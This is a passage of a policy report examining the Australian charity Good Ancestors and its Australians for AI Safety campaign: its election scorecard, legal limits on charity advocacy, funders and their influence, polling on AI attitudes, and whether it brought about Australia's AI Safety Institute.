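Good Ancestors said in its account of the 2023 letter that it had "volunteered its support and expertise" to Australians for AI Safety, as if to a separate body. By April 2025 Australians for AI Safety described itself as an initiative "coordinated by the charity Good Ancestors", and it listed Sadler as the contact on its press releases. Statements from the campaign and the charity therefore probably come from largely the same people, although the experts who sign the letters are independent of both.

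The charity sends out most of its announcements through EIN Presswire, a commercial press release service. Websites such as Journal of Cyber Policy and Kalkine Media then publish them nearly word for word. This makes a release easy to find but doesn't show that editors judged it newsworthy. An ABC interview is better evidence of public attention because a producer chose to broadcast it. The same argument can also appear in more than one opinion piece. Open Forum's *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?* uses the same words as the article in The Strategist to warn about dependence becoming a bargaining chip and to quote Toby Ord.

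The charity can also use its knowledge of government when pressing it from outside. When it publicised the DNA letter, Sadler said in a statement carried by EIN Presswire that the agriculture and home affairs departments had been leading a joint group on synthetic biology and AI, called SYNAPSE, for over a year. "Government knows this is a problem," he added. Naming the responsible group makes it harder for a minister to answer that the matter is new and needs study.

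### The 2025 federal election

The campaign's largest public effort came before the election of 3 May 2025. It began on 24 March with an open letter and a scorecard. The letter asked the next government for an AI safety institute and an AI Act, and the scorecard showed where parties and candidates stood on both. EIN Presswire's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025) announced that the scorecard would change as parties released their policies.

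Campaigners had picked two requests they thought the next government could realistically meet. They also saw a good chance that no party would win a majority, which would let independents and small parties bargain over the government's programme. Promises were therefore worth collecting even from candidates who had no hope of forming a government.

By 7 April more than 200 experts, public figures and other citizens had signed the letter. Two days later the campaign held an online town hall. David Shoebridge, the Greens' spokesperson on AI, had agreed to come, and the organisers had also invited Husic for Labor and Sussan Ley for the Liberals. The organisers said they wanted views that didn't all match the letter. The expert panel included Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor who has criticised voluntary standards, and Jisoo Kim, a former media adviser to the conservative prime minister Scott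 Morrison. Kim argued that businesses wanted clear rules.

The campaign compiled the scorecard from the answers that parties and candidates gave it. Voters could enter their electorate, see who had answered, and use the website to email those who had not. They could also read each major party's response and the experts' assessment of it. Australians for AI Safety published these results on 30 April:

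| Party | Position on an AI safety institute and an AI Act |
|---|---|
| Greens | Supported both |
| Animal Justice Party | Supported both |
| Indigenous-Aboriginal Party of Australia | Supported both |
| Trumpet of Patriots | Supported both |
| Libertarian Party | Generally opposed, calling them "government schemes" |
| Coalition (Liberals and Nationals) | Criticised Labor's record, with no clear position of its own |
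| Labor | No clear position |

Pocock and some other independents also supported both requests. The Greens and Trumpet of Patriots, a right-wing populist party, agreed on them, which suggests that the requests were not tied to one side of politics. Their agreement is weaker evidence of commitment, since a party that will not govern can support the requests without having to fund them or deal with the companies.

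The Coalition wrote that Labor had held roundtables, commissioned reports and announced advisory bodies instead of taking "decisive action", but did not say whether a Coalition government would create an institute or pass an Act. Labor was no more specific when Human Rights Watch's *Australia 2025 Election Questionnaire* (2025) asked how its AI regulations would protect people's data, particularly children's. It promised that Australia would be a leader in "safe and responsible adoption" of AI and that work on privacy reform would continue. Parties likely to win often answer like this, because a vague reply loses them few votes and leaves them free to decide their policies after the election.

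Australians for AI Safety later said that "tens of thousands" of Australians had used the scorecard, and called this a sign that AI safety was becoming a national issue. The campaign didn't explain whether it was counting people or visits. Even 90,000 users would be half of one per cent of the roughly 18 million people enrolled to vote. A few thousand users in one marginal seat could still worry a candidate there, particularly if they emailed the candidate, so the number of emails each candidate received would be more informative than the national total.

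Labor won 94 of the 150 seats in the lower house, so it did not need to bargain there with the parties that had said yes. It still needed outside votes to pass laws in the Senate, where the Greens' votes would be enough. But senators who support an AI Act cannot make a government introduce one. The campaigners next wrote to Ayres on his first day as industry minister.

### What a charity may do in an election

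Changing the law can be a charitable purpose in Australia if the change furthers another charitable purpose. Not-for-profit Law's *Registration as a charity with the ACNC* (2025), a guide from a legal service for community groups, lists the safety of the Australian public among those other purposes. Seeking an AI Act to protect the public would therefore qualify.

A charity can't have the purpose of promoting or opposing a party, but the Charities Act 2013 allows it to inform people about the policies of parties and candidates, including by comparing or ranking them. It can therefore publish a scorecard showing that the Greens support an AI Act and Labor hasn't decided, but it can't set out to get Greens elected. Sadler's advice to voters in the April release, to vote with "future-focused issues like AI in mind", didn't name a party. Under separate electoral rules, groups that spend above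 a threshold on material meant mainly to influence votes must report to the electoral commission.

Other charities use scorecards more forcefully. In 2025 the Australian Conservation Foundation, an environmental group, asked readers of its scorecards to pledge their vote "for climate and nature" and forwarded the pledges to their local candidates. Many charities are still unsure what advocacy they can do. The regulator, the ACNC, listed policy advocacy among the topics charities asked about most in the first half of 2025.

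### Churches, unions and young people

Experts can show that a proposal is sound, but they are a small share of voters. In 2025 Good Ancestors said it had widened its work on building support outside government to include churches, unions, animal advocates and youth advocates.

In the most visible partnership, two regional bodies of the Uniting Church in Australia, covering Queensland, Victoria and Tasmania, offered congregations postcards about AI and an email that members could paste and send to Ayres. In the email, the sender welcomed the AI safety institute, which Ayres had already announced, and asked for an AI Act, compulsory reporting of serious harms, and delivery of the safety measures in the National AI Plan. The sender also complained that technology companies had skewed the debate by playing down the dangers. The email didn't mention extinction or future generations.

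A minister's office can recognise a template email and may send the same reply to everyone who uses it. The emails are still informative, because a churchgoer who sends one has spent a few minutes on AI policy, which most voters never do, and churches have members in electorates where effective altruism has none.

The church's named partners were Good Ancestors, the Australians for AI Safety campaign and the charity Global Shield. Good Ancestors coordinates the campaign, and Sadler is on the board or an advisory board of Global Shield. The three partners are therefore less independent of each other than they seem, and the church is the only new participant.

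There is less evidence of the other partnerships. The charity didn't tell donors which unions it worked with or what they had done. One public sign of work on behalf of younger people is a comment given for the scorecard's release by Taylor Hawkins of Foundations for Tomorrow, which campaigns for long-term policy. She called the Coalition's answer an example of "policrastination", or putting off hard decisions, because the Coalition accused Labor of inaction but proposed no action of its own. Unions would be valuable allies because of their ties to the Labor Party. But they have their own priorities for AI, such as jobs and monitoring at work, and the charity might have to spend time on those in an alliance.

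### Money and staff

All registered charities in Australia lodge an annual statement with the regulator, and medium and large ones add a financial report, according to Not-for-profit Law's *Financial reporting for charities* (2025). Good Ancestors Policy received A$695,000 in 2023, spent A$146,000 and ended the year with assets of about A$700,000, according to CivicGraph's copy of the figures. Only A$27,000 of its income appears as donations, so most of the rest was probably grants.

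The surplus is surprising because the Manifund grantmaker who gave the team US$5,000 thought it might well close. The grantmaker's note is undated, so a large grant could have arrived after it, which would explain the surplus. Charities also often receive several years' funding at once. At its 2023 rate of spending, Good Ancestors Policy could have lasted nearly five years, but it has since grown. In 2023 it had one full-time post. Two years later its named team included Sadler, Nathan Sherburn, Freeman and Emily Grundy. It said recent grants had allowed it to hire Freeman, who used to run Giving What We Can, and Grundy, a former AI governance researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

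The fiscal sponsor, the Good Ancestors Project, had its own income of about A$1.3 million in 2023 and spent slightly more than that, according to CivicGraph. Combining the two companies' incomes would make the policy charity look almost three times its real size.

The annual figures don't identify donors. For that, one has to go to the funders and to the charity's own statements:

| Funder | Amount | Purpose | Date |
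|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | US$582,000 over two years | Advocacy on catastrophic risks | Undated |
| Open Philanthropy | A$46,140 (about US$31,100) | Chelsea Liang's biosecurity work at the charity | Undated |
| Astral Codex Ten | US$65,000 | Policy advocacy | February 2024 |
| Astral Codex Ten | US$65,000 | Continued operation | October 2025 |
| Manifund grantmaker | US$5,000 | Support for Sadler's team | Undated |
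| Britain's AI institute | Not given | Research on new AI risks | By 2025 |

The largest sum appears in Open Philanthropy's *Good Ancestors Policy Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy*, which describes two grants. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, reports a different figure of US$523,800 over two years. That is exactly 90% of US$582,000, so Good Ventures most likely paid nine-tenths and another donor paid the rest. Open Philanthropy's *Chelsea Liang Biosecurity Policy in Australia* describes a much smaller grant for Liang. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025.

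Passages collected by the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki show that the blog has supported Sadler twice. For the second round, *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 42 grants from 654 applications, or about one in sixteen. In the earlier round, the blog credited Ashby's team with influencing policy on pandemics, tax deductions and AI safety, and said that Ashby had recommended Sadler to continue the work. Manifund also lists that grant and describes its purpose as "lobbying in Australia".

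The Manifund grantmaker had some sympathy with another donor's view that Australian policy may not matter much for catastrophic risk. The grantmaker also worried about backing too many speculative projects, a known difficulty with hits-based giving, in which a funder accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes. One argument for the grant was that Australia was the first country to introduce plain tobacco packaging, and more than 20 others then copied it. This example came from Liang, a friend and colleague of the grantmaker who had worked at the charity, and the grantmaker disclosed this as a minor conflict of interest. The comparison is generous, because any country can regulate the cigarette packets sold in its shops, but testing a frontier model before release usually requires the cooperation of a company in California.

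Good Ancestors doesn't want more than half its funding to come from any one donor. To accept US$291,000 for a year from its largest funder (half of Open Philanthropy's two-year total), it would need at least as much from other donors. The charity therefore tells small donors that each dollar they give "unlocks" another from a larger funder. This is true only when a large funder wants to give more and the limit is preventing it. Open Philanthropy accounts for about four-fifths of the sums in the table, but the table covers several years and omits any grants the charity has not publicised, so it doesn't show whether the charity has kept to its limit.

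Good Ancestors has pressed Australia to create an institute that would work with Britain's, which has paid for some of the charity's research. Such work can improve a small charity's reputation with officials, and Good Ancestors says it does research partly "to boost credibility". Nothing suggests that the British institute asked for anything in return, but an Australian minister would want to know about the payment when the charity cites Britain as a model.

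### The argument about the funders

In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding a fellowship programme that placed AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. It also described how people close to effective altruism had gained influence over the British government's plans for AI. Critics objected that a few wealthy people had bought a disproportionate say in a new area of policy, and that their interest in extinction drew attention away from current harms such as discrimination and surveillance. Some also thought that strict rules for advanced AI would benefit the largest companies, which can afford to comply.

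The same few donors appear in many places. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a US$288,000 grant from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, to the Center for AI Policy in Washington, along with his grants to several other organisations working on AI or biosecurity. When the same donors fund researchers, campaigners and advisers, a minister can hear what looks like a broad consensus from people who share funders and assumptions.

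Good Ancestors is exposed to this criticism even though it lobbies from outside government. Limiting how much any single donor gives does little to widen its support if the other donors belong to the same movement. Open Philanthropy, Astral Codex Ten and the Manifund grantmaker make their own decisions, but all of them were looking for ways to reduce catastrophic risk. Most of the money in the table also comes from abroad. When Astral Codex Ten announced the 2025 grant, it said Australia was a base for building influence in small Pacific nations, which vote as a bloc in bodies such as the United Nations. The charity may have no such plan, but a Pacific diplomat could reasonably object to an American blog paying for influence over her country's vote.

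Defenders reply that technology companies have far more money for lobbying and that, without philanthropy, ministers would hear mostly from those companies. This argument is persuasive in Australia, where Good Ancestors says that charity law and a lack of major philanthropy make local money hard to find. Defenders also point out that funders usually choose people who already agree with them. Sadler was working on longtermist policy before the grants from Astral Codex Ten, so the money probably let him do more of it and didn't change his mind. The merits of a proposal such as incident reporting also don't depend on who funded its author.

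These replies answer the charge of corruption better than the charge of unequal influence. A donor can affect policy without changing anyone's opinions, by paying people it agrees with to work full-time while someone with a different view of AI writes submissions in the evenings. The Uniting Church's involvement helps answer the second charge, because its members were free to reject the campaign and had no Open Philanthropy grant to protect.

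Despite the suspicion about commercial motives, the charity's proposals don't look designed to benefit its funders' investments. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic. Of the proposals, a permit to train on copyrighted work would help Anthropic and its competitors, but compulsory incident reports and liability for harm would cost them money, and a treaty to cap AI capability could threaten their whole business.

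The grant records settle little of this. Open Philanthropy's public description of its US$582,000 grant is two sentences long and gives no targets, conditions or results. It shows that a funder wanted more advocacy on catastrophic risk in Australia and paid for it. To learn whether the funder also shaped the advocacy, one would need the grant agreement, or a case in which the charity changed its position after receiving the money. Evidence of the charity's influence on ministers would have to come from departmental briefs and drafts that show what officials intended before the charity spoke to them and what they decided afterwards.

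## What surveys and experiments show about public opinion

Ministers are more likely to take up a charity's proposal if they think voters want it. In 2024 Good Ancestors gave "overwhelming public concern about the risks of AI" as a reason to press senators on safety. Its white paper cites polls in which 86% of Australians support a new regulatory body and 94% think Australia should lead on AI governance. In other polls, too, most Australians are wary of AI and want the government to regulate it. The polls are less informative about what people would give up for safer AI, or whether they have future generations in mind.

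### Who ran the polls

Much of the Australian polling on AI comes from people who already want stronger rules. Researchers at the University of Queensland and their partners run the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA). The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund funded its first wave in early 2024. The technical report on the second wave is dated 26 November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026), Noetel, one of the researchers, presented the results alongside an argument for compulsory safety testing.

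SafeAI, a campaign for clear, enforceable AI rules, takes the figures in its *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) from a survey by the polling company Talbot Mills Research. The Minderoo Foundation, a large Australian philanthropy, presents the same survey as its own in Calabrese (2026), *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first*. EIN Presswire carried a YouGov poll on copyright that Good Ancestors commissioned. Foundations for Tomorrow's *The Future Generations Policy Brief* relies on a survey led by the group EveryGen.

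The Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank with less at stake, included one question about AI in its annual survey, reported in *Poll 2026* (Lyons-Jones, 2026).

| Survey | Who was behind it | People | Fieldwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARA, second wave | University of Queensland and partners | 933 | 2025 |
| SafeAI | Minderoo Foundation | 2,010 | 20–28 January 2026 |
| Lowy Institute Poll | Lowy Institute | 2,013 | 2–15 March 2026 |
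| YouGov on copyright | Good Ancestors | 1,511 | 26 March–2 April 2026 |
| Future generations | EveryGen | Not given | Not given |

The Lowy poll also has the best sample. Its pollsters used a panel recruited at random by telephone or address, whereas many online panels consist of volunteers. Even so, most of the people they approached never joined, and the overall response rate was 2.6%. The stated margin of error of about 2.2 points covers only random sampling error, not any bias that would arise if people who answer surveys think differently about technology from people who don't.

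### Agreement that costs nothing

In the EveryGen survey, 97% of Australians said current policies must consider the interests of future generations, 81% said politicians focus too much on the short term, and 79% supported a commissioner for future generations. Foundations for Tomorrow gives these figures without the sample size, date or question wording.

Even if the sample were perfect, a minister could learn very little from the 97% who agreed that policy must consider future generations. Someone who wants to close a coal mine for the climate could agree, and so could someone who wants to keep it open so that the town still has jobs in 2060. The 79% figure for a commissioner is more useful because a government could create that office. But people might feel differently about a commissioner who could delay a housing project than about one who writes an annual report.

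People also tend to agree with the statements pollsters read to them. In an American experiment, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked one group whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and asked another group whether they agreed that social conditions are more to blame. A majority of each group agreed.

Something similar may have happened in a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, which Australians for AI Safety used in that year's election campaign. According to Melbourne Business School, 77% of Australians agreed that AI regulation is necessary and only 30% thought current laws and safeguards were adequate. But 80% expected oversight by the government and existing regulators, 76% international laws, and 77% regulation shared with industry. People can want all of these at once, but the last is hard to reconcile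 with SARA, in which only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. A minister who prefers voluntary codes and a campaigner who wants an AI Act could both cite large majorities from the study to support their positions.

SARA partly avoided the problem by making people choose between opposites. When asked whether they worried more that the government would regulate AI too little or too much, 74% said too little. In another question, 72% said the government should put managing risks ahead of driving innovation. These results are better evidence than the 97% because an easily led respondent can't agree with both sides. However, they are weakened by the fact that people with no opinion also had to pick a side.

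### How the options change the result

The Lowy poll and the SafeAI survey, less than two months apart, both measured whether people think AI's risks outweigh its benefits. In the Lowy poll, 64% said the risks were greater, up from 52% in 2024, and 34% said the benefits were greater. In the SafeAI survey, the figures were 46% and 33%, and 21% were unsure. Hardly anyone in the Lowy poll answered "don't know".

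Excluding respondents who were unsure raises SafeAI's figure from 46% to 58%, so they account for much of the gap between the two polls. Differences in sampling and in the other survey questions may account for the rest. The polls also differ on how concern varies with age. Lyons-Jones found similar views at all ages, but in SafeAI's survey 54% of people over 60 thought the risks were greater, compared with 39% of those aged 30 to 44.

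Both surveys show that the public is wary, but "nearly two-thirds" gives a different impression from "fewer than half". SafeAI states in its summary that "most" Australians think the risks outweigh the benefits, although the figure it gives a few lines later is 46%.

Talbot Mills then offered three approaches to regulation. Strict rules "even if it slows innovation" got 36%, a balanced approach that would protect people and still allow innovation got 53%, and minimal rules got about 5%. It then asked those who had chosen balance which way they leaned, "even if only slightly". Support for strict rules rose to 69% when those who leaned towards them were included.

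The 36% is probably too low as a measure of support for an AI Act, because Good Ancestors would describe its own Act in much the same way as the balanced option, which promised protection without drawbacks. Nearly half of the 69% had first chosen another option, so that figure is too high as a measure of support for slowing AI down. Support for strict rules rose on both versions of the question after August 2025, by eight points on the first and five on the second. Since the wording stayed the same, that rise is better evidence of a change in opinion than either total is of the level of support.

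Many of these opinions were probably formed on the spot. Only 9% had heard of the AI Safety Institute or the National AI Plan. After reading that the institute was meant to help keep people safe by building expertise and supporting regulators, 57% expected it to be effective. Most of them had only that one sentence to judge by, and mentioning the institute's small budget might have changed the figure.

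### The copyright poll

For Good Ancestors' own poll, YouGov gave people some background on data centres and copyright, then asked about the charity's plan to allow AI training while paying creators from a fund. When YouGov asked whether Australia should develop more flexible copyright laws to attract AI investment, with new measures to support creators, 48% said yes, 24% said no and 28% didn't know. The poll did not cover AI safety.

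The third question drew more support. It asked people to suppose that current law sent AI companies overseas, then to choose between a new arrangement that "still supports Australian creators" and the present law, under which creators would "receive little or no payment". The new arrangement got 61% and the present law 15%, a result EIN Presswire used in its headline. But the rights holders who oppose the charity reject the question's premise. They want AI companies to negotiate licences with them, whereas the question assumed that keeping the present law would leave creators largely unpaid.

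SafeAI's pollsters got a different impression from focus groups in May 2026. According to SafeAI's *Data Privacy, Data Centres and Copyright* (2026), participants showed "no particular appetite" for softening copyright law to encourage investment, and many doubted that the investment would go elsewhere. They did like a capped fee, modelled on radio, that AI companies would pay and artists would share. This is similar to the fund that 57% supported in the YouGov poll. Both the poll and the focus groups found support for making AI companies pay artists, but they differed on whether the promise of investment persuades people. Focus groups cannot show how common a view is, but they can show that a question confuses people. Many participants struggled with the idea that it matters where a company trains its model, and the YouGov question depends on that idea.

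### What people would give up

Noetel's boldest claim from SARA is that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying. He reports that 94% of Australians expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which kills about 150 people a year, and compares this with forecasters' estimates of a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. A risk 4,000 times that of flying would mean about 600,000 deaths a year, or roughly five full airliners a day.

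The figure of 600,000 deaths a year averages a small chance of an enormous disaster with a large chance of none, and AI has not actually killed anywhere near that many people. Almost all of the "gap" comes from the forecasts. The survey added only the finding that people want AI to be very safe, and respondents did not have to say what they would give up for that.

Other questions in the survey did involve a sacrifice. Eighty per cent said they would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if that cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority said they would accept a delay of 50 years. A 60-year-old who accepts a 50-year delay gives up nearly all the benefits of advanced AI in their own lifetime. They may do so out of concern for descendants, or because they expected little benefit from AI in the first place, and the question did not mention any benefits.

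When another question named the benefits, about half of those surveyed would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. The other half would apparently accept some risk, so the public seems less cautious when the benefits are large and personal.

The delay question also told people to assume a risk of 5%, even if they privately thought it was one in a million. No Australian government could offer voters the trade it described. A cut of 4.5 percentage points is 45 times as large as the one Shulman and Thornley assumed for a package of measures costing hundreds of billions of dollars. The answers show that people would give up a lot for a large gain in safety, but not what they would give up for the smaller and less certain gain from a safety institute.

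Noetel also uses the survey to argue that regulation would increase AI use, since nine in ten people said safeguards such as independent audits would increase their trust. Good Ancestors made a similar argument to the Treasury. However, the most common reason people gave for not using AI was privacy (57%), compared with 32% who cited distrust of the companies. Testing models for dangerous abilities would do little about privacy. Distrust also doesn't stop everyone from using AI. In SafeAI's survey, 58% of people used AI, and 52% of those users thought it was moving too fast.

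### How AI ranks among people's worries

AI ranked third among ethical concerns in the Governance Institute of Australia's Ethics Index, behind housing and the cost of living, according to HCAMag's *AI ranks among top ethical challenges for Australians in 2025* (2025). Of the 1,000 people surveyed, 29% named AI, seven percentage points more than a year earlier. This is high for a new subject, but people who find AI ethically troubling, or even want strict rules for it, may still choose a party for its housing policy.

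AI ranked lower in SafeAI's survey, coming eighth out of ten issues that people rated for importance, with 68% calling it important. Digital privacy came first with 87%, followed by the future of employment with 83%. Most of the ten issues were about technology, so the ranking doesn't show how AI compares with issues such as hospitals or rents.

Results like these depend heavily on which threats are listed. The Australian National University's National Security College surveyed about 6,000 people on 15 threats in July 2025, and Startup Daily lists the use of AI to attack people and businesses first among the most serious. The Lowy list had no item for AI, and cyber attacks from other countries came top, with 62% calling them critical. People may have had the same fear in mind in both surveys, but it was counted as concern about AI only in the first.

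Few people think first of losing control of AI. When Talbot Mills asked people to name AI's biggest risk in their own words, 22% mentioned jobs, 15% misinformation and manipulation, 15% privacy, 11% crime and 10% loss of control. Only 2% mentioned bias, which is central to many critics of the AI industry. On a list of 17 concerns, "AI becoming conscious, and surpassing our ability to control it" ranked second to last, although 68% were still at least moderately concerned about it. That item combines two ideas, so someone who fears uncontrollable AI but thinks machine consciousness is nonsense would not know how to answer.

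The first wave of SARA gave a much more alarming picture. When asked to choose three priorities for the government, the 1,141 respondents most often picked preventing "dangerous and catastrophic outcomes from AI". Someone worried about scams or faulty medical advice could reasonably have picked that option too, because both are dangerous. Preventing extinction was a separate option and ranked lower. Talbot Mills' open question is a better guide to what people think of without prompting.

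Belief that AI could cause human extinction varies with the question asked. In an October 2025 Roy Morgan text-message survey of Australian adults, one in four agreed that AI presents a risk of human extinction within two decades. In the first SARA wave, about a third of respondents thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years, and about eight in ten agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. These answers are compatible, since most people also want governments to guard against nuclear war without expecting one soon. But a campaigner who quoted only the last figure would mislead a minister about how many voters are afraid.

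These results suggest that Good Ancestors, which has used several frames, should start with crime, privacy or jobs when speaking to the public. They are less useful for deciding what to say to officials, who have read more about AI than most voters and may respond differently.

### Experiments on legacy and later generations

To learn whether mentioning future people changes anyone's mind, researchers have to give similar groups different messages and compare what the groups do, because polls cannot show this.

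Some of the earliest evidence came from Kimberly Wade-Benzoni, who studies decisions that affect later generations, and her colleagues. In an experiment published in 2012, some people read about a death in an air accident and others about a mathematician. All could win $1,000 and promise part of it to charity. Those who had read about the mathematician promised about $260 to a charity that stressed present needs and $100 to one that stressed future needs. Those who had read about the death did the opposite, promising about $80 for present needs and $235 for future ones. Wade-Benzoni and her colleagues proposed that thinking about death makes people want to leave something behind.

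That is a very large effect for one short article, and later research gives a reason for caution. In the Many Labs 4 project, 21 laboratories tried and failed to reproduce another well-known effect of thinking about death, on how people judge critics of their country. Wade-Benzoni's effect is a different one and could still be real, but it needs support from larger studies.

In a 2015 study of about 300 Americans, Lisa Zaval, Ezra Markowitz and Elke Weber asked some participants to write a short essay on what they wanted to be remembered for, then let all participants give part of a possible $10 bonus to an environmental charity. The essay writers gave more than the others and expressed stronger intentions to protect the environment. However, the essay was about the writer's own reputation, and a person can care about being remembered well by her grandchildren without thinking about people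 in the year 2500.

Stylianos Syropoulos, Kyle Fiore Law, Liane Young and their colleagues have found that people who feel responsible for future generations, or who hold longtermist views, also tend to support action on climate change. Something else, such as a general concern for strangers, may explain both. If so, a message that made people feel more responsible for future generations might not change which policies they support.

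The largest relevant experiment, which Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published in 2024, tested 11 ways of encouraging action on climate change among 59,440 people in 63 countries. One group wrote a letter for a child they knew to read 25 years later, describing what they were doing to keep the planet habitable. This raised support for climate policy by 2.6%, more than any other method. None of the 11 methods made people put more effort into a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several made them put in less.

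An appeal to the next generation can probably shift support for a policy a little. The child in the letter was alive and the writer knew the child personally, which is the easiest kind of future person to care about. People have also heard for decades that climate change will harm their grandchildren, whereas the dangers they associate with AI are mostly to their own jobs and data.

None of these four teams measured support for an AI law in the experiments described here. A direct test would describe the same AI Act to everyone, but give one group a reason about future people and another a reason about present safety. If one message raised support from 60% to 62.6%, researchers would need about 5,500 people in each group, more than twice the whole sample of the Lowy poll, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

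### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics of organisations like Good Ancestors often argue that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects versions of this argument from the press. A 2023 *Nature* editorial said that such talk encourages a race between nations and lets a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate. Thorstad has argued that companies use it to look responsible while avoiding pressure over present harms, and that politicians use it to hide their own failures.

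Swoboda and colleagues restate the argument as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- it lets technology executives dominate discussions of policy while they argue for self-regulation;
- it lets AI companies turn public debate towards future risks;
- it leads politicians to focus legislation on AI that doesn't exist yet.

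The second premise is that if it has these effects, it distracts from harms that AI causes today.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they see no evidence that warnings caused this. They think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted the money and that the rapid progress then caused the warnings. More investment could also pay for work on present problems. They also point out that academics, politicians and people from civil society, as well as executives, signed the best-known statement on extinction risk.

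These are fair replies, but they show only that the critics haven't proved their case. A list of signatories doesn't show who gets to meet ministers. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so he isn't neutral in the dispute.

The companies' interests are more mixed than the critics suggest. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, made a version of the distraction argument when he said that current problems deserve our full attention. A company that builds frontier models might well prefer a debate about misinformation to a law requiring it to test those models before release.

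In a 2025 *PNAS* paper, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that warnings about AI catastrophe distract the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three preregistered experiments, publishing their plans before collecting the data. They showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. The order of concern was the same in SafeAI's survey of Australians, where jobs and misinformation ranked well ahead of loss of control.

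This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that a frightening headline makes people stop thinking about bias or job losses, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage. If editors run ten stories about rogue AI and drop ten about faulty welfare decisions, readers never see the dropped stories, and an experiment in which researchers choose the headlines cannot detect that.

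The experiments did not measure distraction among lawmakers, whose time is limited in a way that public worry is not. A parliament has a fixed number of sitting days, and a minister's office has only a few advisers who understand AI. A researcher could look for a measure on present harms that lost its place on the agenda after ministers took up frontier AI. Australia offers some evidence against such distraction, because its Parliament passed a law against sexual deepfakes in August 2024, while the Senate was hearing evidence about catastrophic risk. But that law was narrow and popular, and a privacy reform that needs years of drafting would be easier to displace.

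In 2025 the government abandoned its mandatory guardrails because it preferred to rely on existing law. This was a loss both for people worried about biased hiring tools and for people worried about loss of control, and it is hard to attribute the decision to too much talk of extinction.

Money is different again, because a funder can spend each dollar only once. But a donor who supports Good Ancestors because of extinction risk might otherwise have funded pandemic research or malaria nets, in which case the donation takes no money from work on AI bias. The criticism applies more strongly to a general research agency or a university that moves its existing AI grants towards frontier models. Australia's AI Safety Institute faces the same choice, and how it divides its spending between kinds of harm would be better evidence than any survey of the public.

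## Did the campaign bring about Australia's AI Safety Institute

On 25 November 2025 the Australian government announced that it would set up an AI Safety Institute. Australians for AI Safety, the campaign that Good Ancestors coordinates, had asked for one before that year's election. In EIN Presswire's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), Greg Sadler said, "This wouldn't have happened without sustained effort" from the supporters who signed letters, made submissions and contacted MPs.

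Ministers gave a different explanation for the institute. In *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*, Ayres (2025) told reporters that Australia had signed up to the idea at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister, added that the government was delivering on that commitment. Both accounts could be true, since a government may need domestic pressure to keep an international commitment.

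### What Australia promised in Seoul

The campaign didn't ask for an AI safety institute in its first letter, in July 2023. Good Ancestors came closer that October, when it asked New South Wales for a national laboratory a few weeks before Britain set up the first institute.

Federal officials were making their own plans. In the May 2024 Budget, the government set aside A$15.7 million over two years to coordinate AI policy, regulation and engagement, InnovationAus reported. A week later, Australia signed the Seoul Declaration with nine other countries and the European Union.

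People disagree about what Australia promised there. Charlton described a commitment to establish an institute. The UTS Human Technology Institute (2025), a university centre in Sydney, described a commitment to join an international network of institutes. On its website, Australia's AI Safety Institute describes a commitment to advance the science of AI safety. The declaration's wording is closer to the looser descriptions. Its signatories supported efforts to create or expand safety institutes, research programmes or other relevant bodies, so a government could have honoured it by funding a university laboratory.

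By 2025, campaigners and journalists were treating the agreement as a firm promise to create an institute. InnovationAus' *Australia to Establish AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that Australia was the only signatory without one, and that this had prompted AI safety experts to call for action. The claim seems to depend on counting the EU's AI Office as the institute of countries such as Germany and Italy, which had also signed. But Australia was the only country without an institute among those it usually compares itself with, such as Britain, Canada and Japan.

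### The Senate report and the election

The Senate committee that heard Sadler's evidence published its final report in November 2024. The committee recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses of AI, and David Pocock separately recommended an institute. The government tabled its response more than 16 months later, on 1 April 2026 (Australian Government, 2026). By then it had already announced the institute and chosen to rely on existing law.

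Good Ancestors asked the Treasury for an institute in January 2025, but the March Budget had no money for one. Labor then went into the May election without a clear position, despite the campaign's scorecard.

Treasury's *Mid-Year Economic and Fiscal Outlook 2025–26*, the half-yearly budget update, lists the institute among decisions taken since the pre-election statement of April 2025. It also notes which measures deliver Labor's election promises, and the institute has no such note. Ministers therefore agreed to fund it between April and November 2025, without having promised voters they would. In the same period, the campaign sent its letter to Ayres and the charity sent some of its emails to ministerial staff.

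### An institute in place of a law

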